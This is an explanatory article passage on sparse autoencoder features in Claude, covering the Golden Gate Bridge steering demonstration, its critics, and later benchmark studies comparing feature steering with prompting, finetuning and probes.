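They also tested SAEs on artificial data, where they knew the correct features. The data had 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, all four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, mainly the most common ones. The fourth, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of features active on every input, recovered 43%. Claude's dictionaries explained at least 65% of the variance,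 so that figure alone is little evidence that their features are the ones the model uses.

But the outcome depends on the setup. In a simpler artificial test, Heap and colleagues found that standard SAEs recovered the correct features almost perfectly when the SAE had enough features and a suitable sparsity penalty. Korznikov and colleagues argue that earlier tests of this kind were too easy because they used only about twice as many features as dimensions. They describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

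One remedy is to test the evaluations on dictionaries of known quality. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) does this on artificial data, comparing SAEs with random weights, an SAE with shuffled directions, and a perfect dictionary built from the true features. A useful benchmark should score the perfect dictionary well above the others.

Another check is to train the same SAE twice from different random starting weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that only 30% of the features in a dictionary for the open model Llama 3 8B were shared between such runs. They recommend treating a dictionary as a useful way to divide up a model's activations, not as a complete list of the features the model uses. ReLU SAEs with a penalty like Anthropic's were more consistent between runs.

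If an SAE with random directions also had a feature that fired on the bridge in Greek and Korean, this would weaken the case that the bridge feature's direction in the 34M dictionary is the one Claude uses. It would not weaken the evidence that Claude connects the two names, because the SAE's inputs would still come from the trained model. Finding nearly the same direction in a second SAE training run would strengthen the case for that direction, although two runs could share the same bias.

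## The Golden Gate Bridge steering demonstration

Specificity and sensitivity describe when a feature fires, but not whether it affects what Claude writes. Templeton and colleagues tested for such effects by steering Claude with individual features. In the best-known experiment, Claude claimed to be the Golden Gate Bridge.

### How clamping works

The team steered by clamping, which fixes one feature at a chosen strength whatever the input:

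1. Claude runs as usual up to the middle layer, which gives an activation x at each token.
2. The SAE computes the feature strengths for x and the reconstruction x̂. The remainder, e = x − x̂, is the error.
3. The researchers replace the strength fᵢ of one feature with a fixed value c and recompute the reconstruction.
4. They add the error back unchanged and run the later layers on the result.

Anthropic's researchers clamped the Golden Gate Bridge feature at every token of every input and left the dictionary's reconstruction error unchanged. That error holds up to 35% of the variance in the model's activations. If they had removed it, any change in Claude's output might have come from the missing information rather than from the feature.

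Only one term of the reconstruction changes, so the whole procedure amounts to a single addition:

x′ = x̂ + (c − fᵢ)dᵢ + e = x + (c − fᵢ)dᵢ

In the earlier toy dictionary, the activation (3, 1) had feature strengths of 2.5, 0.5 and 0, a reconstruction of (2.5, 0.5) and an error of (0.5, 0.5). Clamping the first feature to 30 changes the reconstruction to (30, 0.5), and adding the error back gives (30.5, 1). The formula gives the same result, since c − f₁ is 27.5 and d₁ is (1, 0).

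When a feature is inactive, its strength is zero, so clamping just adds c·dᵢ to the activation. The encoder template, which determines when the feature fires, doesn't affect this change. The Wikipedia sentences and photographs tested that template, while steering tests the feature's direction in the decoder. A feature could pass one test and fail the other, so each test adds evidence that the other doesn't provide.

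Although the encoder never produces negative strengths, c can also be negative, which pushes the activation in the opposite direction. The team states c as a multiple of the largest strength seen in the SAE's training data, so "10×" means ten times that maximum.

### What the steered model wrote

When asked about its physical form, Claude normally replied that it had none because it was an AI model. With the bridge feature clamped to 10× its maximum activation, it replied "I am the Golden Gate Bridge" and described its form as "the iconic bridge itself", according to Anthropic's announcement.

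| Feature | Strength | Input | Effect on the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golden Gate Bridge | 10× | A question about Claude's physical form | Claude claims to be the bridge |
| Transit infrastructure | 5× | A prompt that normally leads to no mention of a bridge | Claude mentions a bridge |
| Code error | 3× | Correct Python code | Claude predicts an error message |
| Code error | −5× | The same code with a misspelled variable | Claude predicts the result of the correct code |
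| Functions that add numbers | 5× | A function that multiplies 1 by 2 | Claude answers 3 and explains that the function adds |

The code results test a feature's description more precisely than the bridge result does. If a feature represents addition, clamping it should make the model answer 3 for inputs of 1 and 2, and it did. If the feature represented mistakes in general, there would be no reason to expect 3 rather than another wrong answer. Clamping the code error feature to positive and negative values also had opposite effects, as its description predicts.

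A reader can predict from the label "Golden Gate Bridge" that Claude will bring up the bridge, but not that it will claim to be the bridge. That claim probably depended on the question. The transit result is even less informative, because a bridge fits both "transit infrastructure" and the alternative description, "passages from one side to another".

### Golden Gate Claude

Later that week, Anthropic put a version of Claude with the bridge feature turned up on its public website for 24 hours. When users asked how to spend $10, it recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. It answered a request for a love story with one about a car that longed to cross its beloved bridge on a foggy day. If users asked what it imagined it looked like, it was likely to say the Golden Gate Bridge.

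Anthropic stressed that it had not told the model to pretend to be a bridge or trained it further on new data. It called the method "a precise, surgical change" to the model's internal activations. That description fits the intervention, which changes one direction in one layer, but the effects were much broader. The bridge appeared in answers to most questions, including ones where it was irrelevant. Anthropic's post does not give the strength of the clamp, so the public model may not have used the 10× setting from the paper.

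Simon Willison (2024), a programmer who writes about language models, called the demo "absurdly fun and weird". When he asked for names for a pet pelican, the model's first suggestion was "Golden Gate", for the bird's "striking orange color" and "suspension cables". Its recipe for chocolate-covered pretzels included wiping away fog and keeping the bridge open to pedestrians.

Claude sometimes kept its usual account of itself under steering. In *golden gate claude, round 1*, a long conversation published by the GitHub user riceissa (2024), the model said that it was an AI made by Anthropic and had no physical form. It also denied being obsessed with the bridge, then denied having mentioned it. The user proposed a game in which the model had to avoid mentioning the bridge or San Francisco for ten responses. The model accepted and lost repeatedly, even when it promised to be careful, because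 the steering was still present at every token.

This conversation is only one example, and the later mentions of the bridge are not independent of the earlier ones. The model's opening message welcomed the user to the bridge, and the user's questions kept the conversation on that subject. Even an unsteered model would probably return to the bridge in such a conversation.

Press coverage focused on the model's apparent change of identity. VentureBeat's headline, *Anthropic tricked Claude into thinking it was the Golden Gate Bridge*, presented this change as something Claude believed. The technology podcast Hard Fork's *Google Eats Rocks + A Win for A.I. Interpretability + Safety Vibe Check* (2024) described the experiment as "a major breakthrough" in understanding how language models work. The model's answers under steering are poor evidence of a belief, especially since it also wrote to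 riceissa that it had no physical form.

*Interpreting LLMs by Anthropic*, a blog post from the UCSF NeuroAI Lab, compared the steered model's answers to symptoms of dementia. The writer gave Claude 3 Opus some of the answers, framed as an interview between a neurologist and a patient with dementia, and asked for a diagnosis. Claude 3 Opus listed perseveration (returning to the same subject regardless of context), invented memories and preserved grammar. The framing had already suggested the diagnosis, but the list is a reasonable summary of the chats, because the steering changed the model's subject matter much more than its ability to write sentences. The writer also warned that someone could use the method to make a model favor a particular politician.

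### Why the strength had to be so high

Templeton and colleagues typically had to clamp features beyond their observed range to get interesting results. They mostly tried values between −10× and 10×, and the strength needed varied by feature. They suspect they needed such large values because they changed only one feature at a time, whereas related features normally fire together. For example, the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge" activates features for the landmark, the common noun and the names of bridges.

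Suppose that five such features can each push Claude towards writing about the bridge with a strength of up to 10, and that Claude starts to do so when the total reaches 40. Ordinary text about the bridge could activate all five, for a total of 50. A single feature would have to reach four times its maximum to get to 40 alone. If this explanation is right, the bridge feature normally makes Claude write about the bridge only in combination with other features.

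One could test the explanation by clamping all five features together at ordinary strengths in an unrelated conversation. If Claude then brought up the bridge, the result would support the explanation. If it didn't, the clamp may need to be strong for another reason, such as to outweigh everything in the prompt that points to a different subject. The 2024 paper does not report this experiment.

Clamping the feature to around 100× its maximum in either direction typically made the model produce nonsense, such as one token repeated indefinitely. The team does not explain why, but a plausible reason is the size of the change relative to the rest of the activation. The table shows the clamped feature's share of the activation's squared length, assuming that 300 other features are active at a strength of 1, all the feature directions are perpendicular, and the clamped feature's maximum is also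 1.

| Strength of the clamped feature | Calculation | Share of the squared length |
|---|---|---|
| 1× | 1 / 301 | 0.3% |
| 10× | 100 / 400 | 25% |
| 100× | 10,000 / 10,300 | 97% |

At 10×, the feature is far more prominent than usual, but most of the activation still represents the rest of the conversation. At 100×, the feature makes up almost all of the activation. Most transformers rescale the activation to a standard size before each layer uses it, so a very large component along one direction shrinks all the others. Real features differ in strength and overlap, so the percentages are only a rough guide.

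Large clamp values also magnify the effect of those overlaps. If another feature's direction has a cosine of 0.05 with the bridge feature's, clamping the bridge feature to c adds 0.05·c along that other direction. If the bridge feature's maximum strength is 10, clamping it to that maximum adds 0.5, and clamping it to ten times the maximum adds 5. A threshold of 1 would block 0.5 but not 5, so concepts that interference normally doesn't activate could start to influence the output.

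Anthropic reports that features for Alcatraz, Ghirardelli Square, the Golden State Warriors basketball team and Alfred Hitchcock's film *Vertigo* have directions near the bridge feature's. Steering the bridge feature should therefore also push Claude somewhat towards San Francisco in general. In riceissa's conversation, the model often wrote about fog, sea wind and the bay without naming the bridge. The overlap between directions could have caused this, but so could a feature that represented only the bridge, since texts about the bridge often mention fog, wind and the bay.

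### What steering shows about meaning

The steering results support the team's label for the bridge feature because they could have contradicted it. Templeton and colleagues chose the label by looking at inputs that activate the feature. They then clamped the feature in conversations where it was inactive, using a dialogue format absent from the SAE's training data. If the direction had represented red paint or suspension cables, there would have been no particular reason for Claude to name this bridge. Claude did name it, which is good evidence that later layers can use the direction to produce text about the Golden Gate Bridge.

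Anthropic concludes that the features are probably a faithful part of how Claude represents the world. That would require Claude to use the bridge feature when it processes ordinary text, at strengths that occur without steering. The demonstration does not test this, because it clamps the feature to 10× its maximum activation.

A feature could pass the steering test even if Claude normally used a different direction. Suppose that later layers read information about the bridge from a direction whose cosine with the feature's direction is only 0.3. Clamping the feature to 10 times its maximum would move the activation along the direction Claude uses by three times that maximum, which might well make Claude talk about the bridge. But removing the feature from an ordinary sentence about the bridge could have little effect, because most of the information would remain.

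Removal is therefore a better test of a feature's ordinary role. The team removed other features by clamping them to zero at one token, then measured how the prediction of the next word changed. In one prompt, John says that he wants to be alone, and Claude has to complete the sentence "John feels". Two features, one for wanting to be alone and one for sadness, most reduced the preference for "sad" over "happy" when removed. Both were active at their natural strengths before removal, so the result is evidence about how Claude processed that sentence.

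Removing a feature can also show whether it matters for a specific question or only relates to the question's subject. When Claude was asked for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played, removing the California and Los Angeles features had a large effect. Removing them had little effect when Claude was asked for his team's biggest rival, though the Kobe Bryant and Los Angeles Lakers features remained important. Templeton and colleagues call the first example somewhat cherry-picked and say that other prompts often revealed no interesting intermediate steps.

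*Scaling Monosemanticity* reports no removal test for the bridge feature. The feature's strong firing is not a substitute, because across the prompt about John and the one about the state capital, the correlation between how strongly a feature fired and how much its removal mattered was only 0.12. One could test the bridge feature by asking Claude which strait the Golden Gate Bridge crosses and setting the feature to zero wherever it fires. If the feature helps produce the answer, removing it should have a larger effect than removing an equally strong but unrelated feature. A small effect would not prove that the feature is unused, since related features could supply the same information.

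The team acknowledged that a feature's effects might differ from what its activations suggest, and wrote that it had seen no evidence of this. But the steering examples in the paper are successes, and the team does not report how many features it tried to steer or how often steering failed. Choosing a different strength for each feature also gave the team several chances to find a convincing result.

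Steering is also weak evidence that a feature has only one meaning. A feature might fire on both the Golden Gate Bridge and Korean palace gates. If later layers respond more strongly to the first meaning, or if an English conversation makes the bridge a more likely topic, clamping the feature could make the model talk about the bridge and never about palaces. The result would match a "Golden Gate Bridge" label even though the feature was polysemantic. A feature with one meaning could also have mixed effects at 10× because of the overlaps described above. Finding a second meaning requires looking at what else makes the feature fire, or steering it in many different contexts.

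### Steering in other languages and with images

The steering examples in the paper all use English text or computer code, and those in Anthropic's two posts are in English. None uses an image as input. The causal evidence from steering therefore does not show that the bridge feature works across languages and images. That claim is based only on which inputs activate the feature.

The simplest extension would be to clamp the feature while a user asks in Korean how to spend 10,000 won. Wherever the feature is inactive, clamping adds the same vector, c·d, in Korean as in English. If Claude recommended a trip to the bridge in fluent Korean, that would mean its later layers can turn the same direction into words in either language. If it switched to English or inserted the English name, the direction might be tied more closely to English than the Wikipedia test suggests.

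Even if steering worked in Korean, it would show only that Claude *can* use the feature's direction in that language. To learn whether it normally does, researchers would need to remove the feature while Claude answers a Korean question about the bridge. With the feature still removed, they should also ask in Korean about a different landmark, to check that the removal does not simply make Claude worse at Korean.

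For images, the test proposed earlier, turning the feature off on a photograph of the bridge, would be more informative than clamping it to a high value on a photograph of something else. With the high clamp, Claude might name the bridge only because the clamp also acts on the text of its answer, where the feature is already known to have this effect. To avoid this, the researchers would have to clamp the feature only at the image positions.

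### Criticism in May 2024

In *EIS XIII*, published the day the paper appeared and before the public demo, Stephen Casper (2024) praised the paper's "brilliant experiments and interesting insights" but argued that it relied on cherry-picked examples and "streetlight demos". In such demos, researchers show what their method happens to do well instead of testing it on a task chosen in advance.

Casper had published ten predictions about the paper on 5 May and judged that Anthropic had fulfilled three. He credited the experiments on safety-related features as a proof of concept for a useful type of task, but did not think the team had shown SAEs to be competitive at finding and removing harmful behavior. He also worried that the research might be better explained as "safety washing", or work that makes a company look safe without making its models safer. A Manifold prediction market on whether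 researchers would publicly fulfill at least eight of the ten predictions by 26 May 2025 resolved to "no".

Casper listed the paper's statement that its features are "multilingual, multimodal" among several general claims that he said oversold the results. He also pointed out that the paper did not cite Bolukbasi and colleagues' work on interpretability illusions. His complaint about the general wording is justified, because the evidence consists of selected features.

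Casper's complaint about usefulness is separate, because a feature could be a faithful part of how Claude represents the bridge and still change its behavior less effectively than further training. Templeton and colleagues state that they steered features mainly to show that the features have the expected causal effects, not to improve on other steering methods. But Casper's point about selection also applies to that narrower aim, because the selected successes do not show how often a feature's label correctly predicts its effect.

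Several commenters on *EIS XIII* defended parts of the work. Chris Leong thought it was important to learn whether the method works on larger models, and that eye-catching results help build interest in the field. Cody Rushing replied that Anthropic's team had been clear that interpretability was far from solved. Ryan Greenblatt thought the work was useful, but he shared some of Casper's concerns and thought the excitement on Twitter was out of proportion to its results.

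Aaron Scher objected that the paper had almost no comparisons with other methods and did not measure the effects of steering on standard benchmarks. For example, Anthropic made Claude flatter a user by clamping a feature for sycophantic praise, but did not test whether clamping it changed Claude's scores on a sycophancy benchmark. The same objection applies to Golden Gate Claude. Anthropic could have given it a fixed set of questions and counted how many answers mentioned the bridge and how many were still correct.

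Zack M. Davis asked Casper whether the steering examples already counted as a practical task. He suggested that steering with features found without human labels might avoid some failures of training on human feedback. Casper answered that the experiments were good, but that they did not begin with a list of intended changes or compare SAEs with the many other ways to change a model's behavior. He accepted that a fair comparison would be difficult, because an SAE requires a lot of computation before it can be used to make any changes, but he still thought one was needed.

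## Controlled tests of steering with dictionary features

In an appendix to their paper, Templeton and colleagues compared feature steering with one other method. They tested whether directions built from a few example texts changed Claude's behavior as effectively as the matching features did. Later studies made larger comparisons and measured the side effects of steering.

These tests bear on two separate questions: whether features are good tools for steering a model, and whether steering confirms what they mean.

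### Directions built from one or two examples

The directions were the few-example probes that the team could not interpret from the texts that activated them most strongly. To steer with one, the team added a multiple of it to Claude's activations, adjusting the multiple by hand until the output changed without becoming nonsense.

"Scaling Monosemanticity" compared steering with a dictionary feature to steering with a direction derived from a few examples, in seven cases. The direction worked about as well as the feature for gender bias and agreement. Only the feature worked for secrecy, sycophancy, code errors, self-improving AI and making methamphetamine.

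This comparison favored the features because the team had picked seven cases in which feature steering was already known to work. That choice excluded any concept that only the few-example method could steer. The team also judged the outputs informally.

The small number of examples was also a disadvantage. Suppose the activations for two texts differ by a vector of length 1 in the concept's direction, plus a perpendicular vector of length 3 from unrelated details such as style. The cosine between the total difference and the concept's direction is then only 1/√(1² + 3²), or about 0.32. If the unrelated details vary at random, averaging the differences over 72 pairs shrinks the unrelated part to a length of 3/√72, or about 0.35, and raises the cosine to about 0.94.

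Templeton and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They write that most applications allow more examples, and that other methods may then work as well as or better than features. They expect features to be valuable mainly for revealing useful directions that nobody had thought to look for.

The comparison offers some support for the features' labels. Most of the directions derived from a few examples failed, even though they were related to the right concepts and carefully tuned. Pushing Claude roughly towards a concept is therefore not always enough to produce the expected behavior.

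### The October 2024 study of bias features

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) tested 29 features of Claude 3 Sonnet, most of them related to social bias or politics. The researchers steered each one at strengths from −20 to 20 and measured the effects with multiple-choice tests. They used MMLU for general knowledge, PubMedQA for biomedical research, BBQ for nine forms of social bias, and two sets of questions for opinions on abortion and immigration.

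Steering between −5 and 5 had relatively little effect on Claude's MMLU accuracy for all 29 features, but accuracy fell sharply outside that range. The study refers to the 2024 paper for its method, so its units are probably also multiples of each feature's maximum activation. If so, the 10× setting that made Claude claim to be the Golden Gate Bridge is outside the range, although the study did not test that feature.

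Strong steering with a feature can make a model's answers useless even when they still fit the feature's label. Durmus and colleagues (2024) give an example in the *Appendix to “Evaluating Feature Steering”*, using the feature for awareness of gender bias. They asked Claude to complete a sentence about a nurse. At a steering strength of 5, Claude used "she" and explained that women have historically dominated nursing. At 12, it ignored the nurse and discussed the shortage of men in elementary teaching, a useless answer that was still about gender and occupations.

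Within the safe range, steering many features changed the model's answers on the expected topic. Raising the feature for opposition to abortion from −5 to 5 increased anti-abortion answers by 50%, while raising the feature for left-wing ideologies reduced them by 47%. Steering with a feature for considering multiple perspectives lowered bias scores in all nine categories of BBQ without reducing accuracy on that test.

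The direction of an effect was harder to predict. Raising the gender bias awareness feature from −5 to 5 increased the gender bias score by 10%, although a reader might expect a decrease. Anthropic points out that its labels describe the topic of the texts that activate a feature, and that a feature for a topic need not favor one side of it.

Some features also affected topics outside their labels (off-target effects). The gender bias awareness feature raised the age bias score by 13%, more than its effect on gender bias. The anti-abortion feature raised anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, compared with 3.9% for the feature chosen to represent immigration. That comparison is not quite even, because the immigration feature's narrow label concerns foreigners taking jobs from native workers.

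### What an off-target effect implies about meaning

A feature that changes answers about both abortion and immigration could have one meaning or two. If it represented both subjects, it should also fire on texts about immigration, and Anthropic reports that the anti-abortion feature does not appear to. There are several ways a feature with one meaning could change answers about both subjects.

The label may be too narrow. For example, if the feature fires most strongly on arguments against abortion but represents social conservatism, that single meaning would also explain a shift in answers about immigration.

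Claude may also have learned from people's writing that those who oppose abortion often favor less immigration. Steering would then change one opinion, and later layers would infer the other from it.

The prompting experiment in the appendix makes this explanation more plausible. Durmus and colleagues gave Claude written instructions to take a position on abortion, then asked it about both topics.

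| Position in the instruction | Anti-abortion answers | Anti-immigration answers |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly for abortion rights | 13.1% | 40.9% |
| Generally for abortion rights | 12.8% | 16.3% |
| Mixed feelings | 46.5% | 34.2% |
| Generally against abortion | 83.0% | 51.5% |
| Strongly against abortion | 68.1% | 48.5% |

The instructions do not mention immigration, yet changing the instruction from "generally for" to "generally against" tripled the share of anti-immigration answers. The sentence "you generally oppose abortion" has no second meaning about immigration, and a feature's effects can likewise spread to related topics without the feature being polysemantic. The table also shows that prompts, like steering, have off-target effects, and that these can be irregular, since the strongest statement for abortion rights produced more anti-immigration answers than mixed feelings did.

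Interference could also explain the off-target effect, since strong steering magnifies small overlaps between directions. If the anti-abortion direction overlaps with one for hostility to immigrants, the effect might be negligible at ordinary strengths.

Steering may push the model's answers towards chance just by disturbing the model. As the researchers raised the feature for political neutrality, anti-abortion answers rose from 32% to 50%, which Anthropic interprets as neutrality. On questions with two options, random guessing would also give 50%. The 29 features include one for Asian food, which would be a useful control. If steering with it changed political answers as much as steering with the neutrality feature did, the neutrality label would explain little of the change.

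To separate these explanations, one could remove any part of the anti-abortion direction that overlaps with known immigration features, then steer again. If the effect on immigration answers disappeared, interference would be the likely cause. If it remained, it would be more likely that the feature has a broader meaning than its label, or that Claude itself links the two opinions. Either way, the off-target effect shows that the label does not predict everything the feature does, which is not enough to show that the feature has two unrelated meanings.

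### A reconstruction with the Eiffel Tower

The bias study measured the effects of steering in Claude, but outside researchers could not rerun it because the model is proprietary. In 2025, a public reconstruction of Golden Gate Claude used steering to try to make Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small open model from Meta, mention the Eiffel Tower.

The experimenters searched Neuronpedia for features whose strongest examples clearly referred to the tower. In layer 15 of the model's 32, they found only one, and its maximum strength in the sample texts was 4.77. They chose it based on the inputs that activate it, so steering fairly tested whether its label also predicted its effect.

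A language model graded each answer from 0 to 2 on three criteria: whether it included the concept, whether it followed the user's instruction, and whether it was fluent. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three grades:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

Grades of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5, but a zero on any criterion makes the score zero. An answer that ignores the Eiffel Tower and one that endlessly repeats "Eiffel" therefore both score zero.

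The useful range of strengths was narrow and varied between prompts. When asked "Who are you?", the model claimed to be a large metal structure at a strength of 8 but produced gibberish at 11. When asked for business ideas, it clearly mentioned the tower at 11, but steering had no obvious effect at 8. The best strength overall was about twice the feature's maximum activation, or half the typical length of an activation in that layer. Strengths above 20, about four times the maximum, almost always produced gibberish, whereas Claude remained coherent at 10 times its feature's maximum. The reason for this difference is unknown.

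On 400 test prompts, the steered model averaged 1.03 for including the concept, 1.35 for following instructions and 0.78 for fluency. Its overall score averaged 0.44. If every answer had received these average grades, the overall score would have been about 1.0, so many answers must have done well on one criterion and failed another. An unsteered model instructed to mention the Eiffel Tower in every response scored 1.67.

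The feature was a far worse steering tool than a one-sentence instruction. The test still supported its label, because steering with the feature made the model write about the Eiffel Tower and even claim to be a metal structure.

The experimenters also compared clamping with adding. The two differ only where the feature is already active. If its strength is 4, adding 8 raises it to 12, while clamping sets it to 8. In this test, clamping made the model mention the tower more often without making its answers worse. Combining a stronger penalty on repeated words with less random sampling also improved fluency.

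Steering eight Eiffel Tower features in four layers at once improved the overall score only slightly. Templeton and colleagues suspected that they needed such high strengths because they changed only one feature at a time. If that were the main problem, steering several related features together should have helped more. But all eight features represented the same landmark, so they may have been redundant, whereas Templeton and colleagues had in mind features with related meanings. Noisy scores also made it difficult to find the best combination of eight strengths.

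### The AxBench comparison

Steering with a feature for one landmark is too small a sample to judge the method. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of detecting and steering 500 concepts at each of four places across two Gemma 2 models. The concepts came from Neuronpedia's labels for features in Google's published dictionaries for these models, so every concept had a feature that was supposed to represent it.

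For the methods that need examples, Wu and colleagues had a language model write 72 responses for each concept that included it. Another 72 responses, from the model they wanted to steer, served as negative examples. They scored steered answers by the harmonic mean of the same three criteria as the Eiffel Tower experiment, which adopted this scoring from AxBench. They used half of the instructions to choose the steering strength for each concept and the other half to measure the score.

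In the table, a detection score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while steering scores run from 0 to 2. LoRA is a form of finetuning that trains a small number of added weights. ReFT-r1 is the researchers' own method, which trains one direction for both detection and steering.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA | Not applicable | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
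| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature that best detects the concept in the examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

With 72 positive and 72 negative examples, the difference between their averages steered better than the SAE features, as Templeton and colleagues had warned might happen. One model wrote the positive examples and another wrote the negative ones, so the difference may partly reflect the two models' writing styles, a handicap that more examples could not remove.

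The detection scores are more direct evidence of what the features mean. The feature whose label matched a concept often failed to separate texts with that concept from texts without it. But when Wu and colleagues used the examples to find the best detector in the same dictionary, the score rose from 0.695 to 0.917. For many concepts, the dictionary must have contained a feature that tracked the concept much better than the one labeled for it. Wu and colleagues attribute the poor results partly to the automatic labels, which often describe particular words and miss more abstract ideas.

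Choosing a better detector did not improve steering, however, and the score fell slightly, from 0.165 to 0.157. Linear probes were among the best methods for detection but among the worst for steering. A direction that reliably indicates a concept therefore does not necessarily produce it, so poor steering is weak evidence that a feature's label is wrong.

The low average is consistent with Golden Gate Claude, because Anthropic demonstrated one selected feature, whereas AxBench averaged over hundreds with labels of uneven quality. Golden Gate Claude would also have lost points on AxBench whenever it neglected a user's question to write about the bridge. Such answers are good evidence of what the feature does, but they give little reason to think it is useful.

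### Choosing features by their effect on the output

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) argue in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* that AxBench used the wrong features. They distinguish input features, which mainly reflect the tokens the model has just read, from output features, which mainly influence the tokens it writes next.

To tell them apart, the researchers pass a feature's direction through the model's final layer to list the 20 tokens it most directly promotes. The input score is the share of the feature's strongest activating tokens that appear on this list. For the output score, they steer the feature strongly while the model processes the neutral phrase "In my experience," and measure how likely the best-ranked token on the list becomes.

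A feature in layer 8 of one Gemma model fires on the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82, but its output score is almost zero. Steering it at high strength made the model repeat "school", as it might after the word "primary". A feature in layer 22 has an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81. Steering it produced a fluent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess, although the feature does not fire most strongly on words for hair.

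Few features scored high on both measures, but a single label might still describe both when a feature fires and what it does. The hair feature, for example, could mean "the next word is probably *hair*", in which case it would fire before the word and make the model write it. The scores also depend on matching individual tokens, so they can miss agreement at the level of ideas. Features in the middle layers, where Anthropic trained its dictionaries for Claude, scored low on both measures, even though the Golden Gate Bridge feature had a recognizable subject in its inputs and its effects.

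Arad and colleagues then repeated the AxBench steering test on the larger Gemma model and kept only features with high output scores. The AxBench figures below come from Wu and colleagues.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features in AxBench | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE features in the new run, unfiltered | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE features with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
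| LoRA in AxBench | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting in AxBench | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues describe this as a two- to threefold improvement over AxBench, but part of the improvement appeared before they filtered anything. They suggest that different instructions or an inconsistent judge may explain the higher scores before filtering. In their own run, filtering raised the score by about 86% in layer 20 and 21% in layer 31.

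Filtering also changes which concepts the average covers. When a feature is dropped for a low output score, its concept is dropped too, whereas the averages for LoRA and prompting include the difficult concepts. The result is therefore more encouraging for someone who can choose among features than for someone who needs to steer towards a particular concept whose feature has been filtered out.

Selecting features by their output makes steering a weaker test of what the features mean. Steering can test a label only if the label could fail, and a filter that removes features without the expected effect removes most of the failures before the test. A high score after filtering is therefore weak evidence of how often labels predict effects across a whole dictionary.

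*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (August 2026) tested several steering methods and tasks. Picking the features whose activity correlated best with a behavior did not give the best steering. Features with directions similar to that of a probe for the behavior tended to steer about equally well, which suggests that a dictionary can divide one useful direction among several features.

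### Labels from people instead of a language model

If inaccurate labels caused much of the poor steering results in AxBench, better labels should help. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) tested this in *Steering LLMs?* with posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with subjects such as "baseball". They looked for features in a Gemma 2 model that fired often on posts with a given tag and rarely on others.

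The researchers' matching score is a version of the F1 score that combines specificity and sensitivity. For example, a feature that fires only on baseball posts, but on just a fifth of them, has a specificity of 1 and a sensitivity of 0.2, so its unadjusted score is 2 × 1 × 0.2 / (1 + 0.2), or 0.33. The researchers adjusted the score to make common and rare tags comparable, then removed features with low output scores and kept the 50 best matches.

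With these labels, SAE features performed nearly as well as LoRA on AxBench, but still worse than prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen also tuned a separate steering strength for each feature, so the labels may not account for all of the improvement. They note that prompting has an advantage as a baseline because the model's developers had trained it to follow instructions.

A version of the pipeline that used only evidence about when features fire gives a more informative result about what the features mean. Its labels also predicted the effects of steering surprisingly well. Because this version did not select features by their effects, those effects were a real test of the labels. The researchers judged the labels only by the grade for including the concept, and used the overall score to judge steering as a tool. That way, an awkward sentence about baseball would not count as evidence that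 the feature does not represent baseball.

They argue that successful steering would confirm a feature's true label and avoid the illusions that Bolukbasi and colleagues found when they interpreted neurons from a single collection of texts. Successful steering does confirm that the feature can cause the labeled concept to appear but, as with the Golden Gate Bridge feature, it does not rule out a second meaning. The matching could also miss a second meaning, because each forum is a separate dataset. A feature that fires on baseball in the sports forum and on an unrelated subject in the law forum could still match "baseball" almost perfectly.

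## Measurements of shared features across languages and images in later models

Most of the missing tests of the Golden Gate Bridge feature require Claude 3 Sonnet's activations, which only Anthropic can read. Templeton and colleagues describe the model as proprietary, and Anthropic does not appear to have released the three SAEs either. Outsiders could do little with the SAEs alone, because an SAE takes activations as input and Anthropic's public service returns only text.

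Outsiders can't query the model any more either. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the company retired Claude 3 Sonnet on its own platforms on 21 July 2025, and requests to retired models fail. Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud set their own retirement dates. Anthropic has promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists, so its researchers could still run the tests.

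Researchers outside Anthropic have to study other models. This work can show how common shared features are and where in a model they occur, which the 2024 examples could not. It can't show what Sonnet's Golden Gate Bridge feature means.

### Overlap between a text and its translation

A simple way to measure sharing is to run a text and its translation through a model and list the features that fire anywhere in each. The overlap is the number of features on both lists divided by the number on at least one. If 200 features fire on each text and 80 fire on both, the two lists contain 200 + 200 − 80 = 320 different features, and the overlap is 80/320, or 25%.

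This figure is lower than the share of each text's features that also fire on the other text, which is 40% here. It also depends on how many features fire on each text. If 100 features fire on the English text and 300 on the Chinese one, it can't exceed 100/300, or 33%, even if all 100 also fire on the Chinese text.

An overlap of 25% is meaningful only relative to a baseline, the overlap between unrelated texts in the same two languages, because some features, such as those that fire on commas, are active in almost any text. If an English paragraph about a bridge and a French paragraph about bread each activate 200 features and share 40 of them, the baseline is 40/360, or 11%. Only the difference between 25% and 11% can come from what the translation has in common with the original.

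Some of that difference may still have nothing to do with meaning. A French translation usually keeps the names and numbers of the English text, so a feature for the string "1937" would count as shared. Texts that only have a subject in common would probably also share many features, such as an English paragraph about suspension bridges in general and a French one about the Golden Gate Bridge. Comparing translations with other texts on the same subject would show how much of the overlap depends on the specific content.

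### Overlap by layer in Claude 3.5 Haiku

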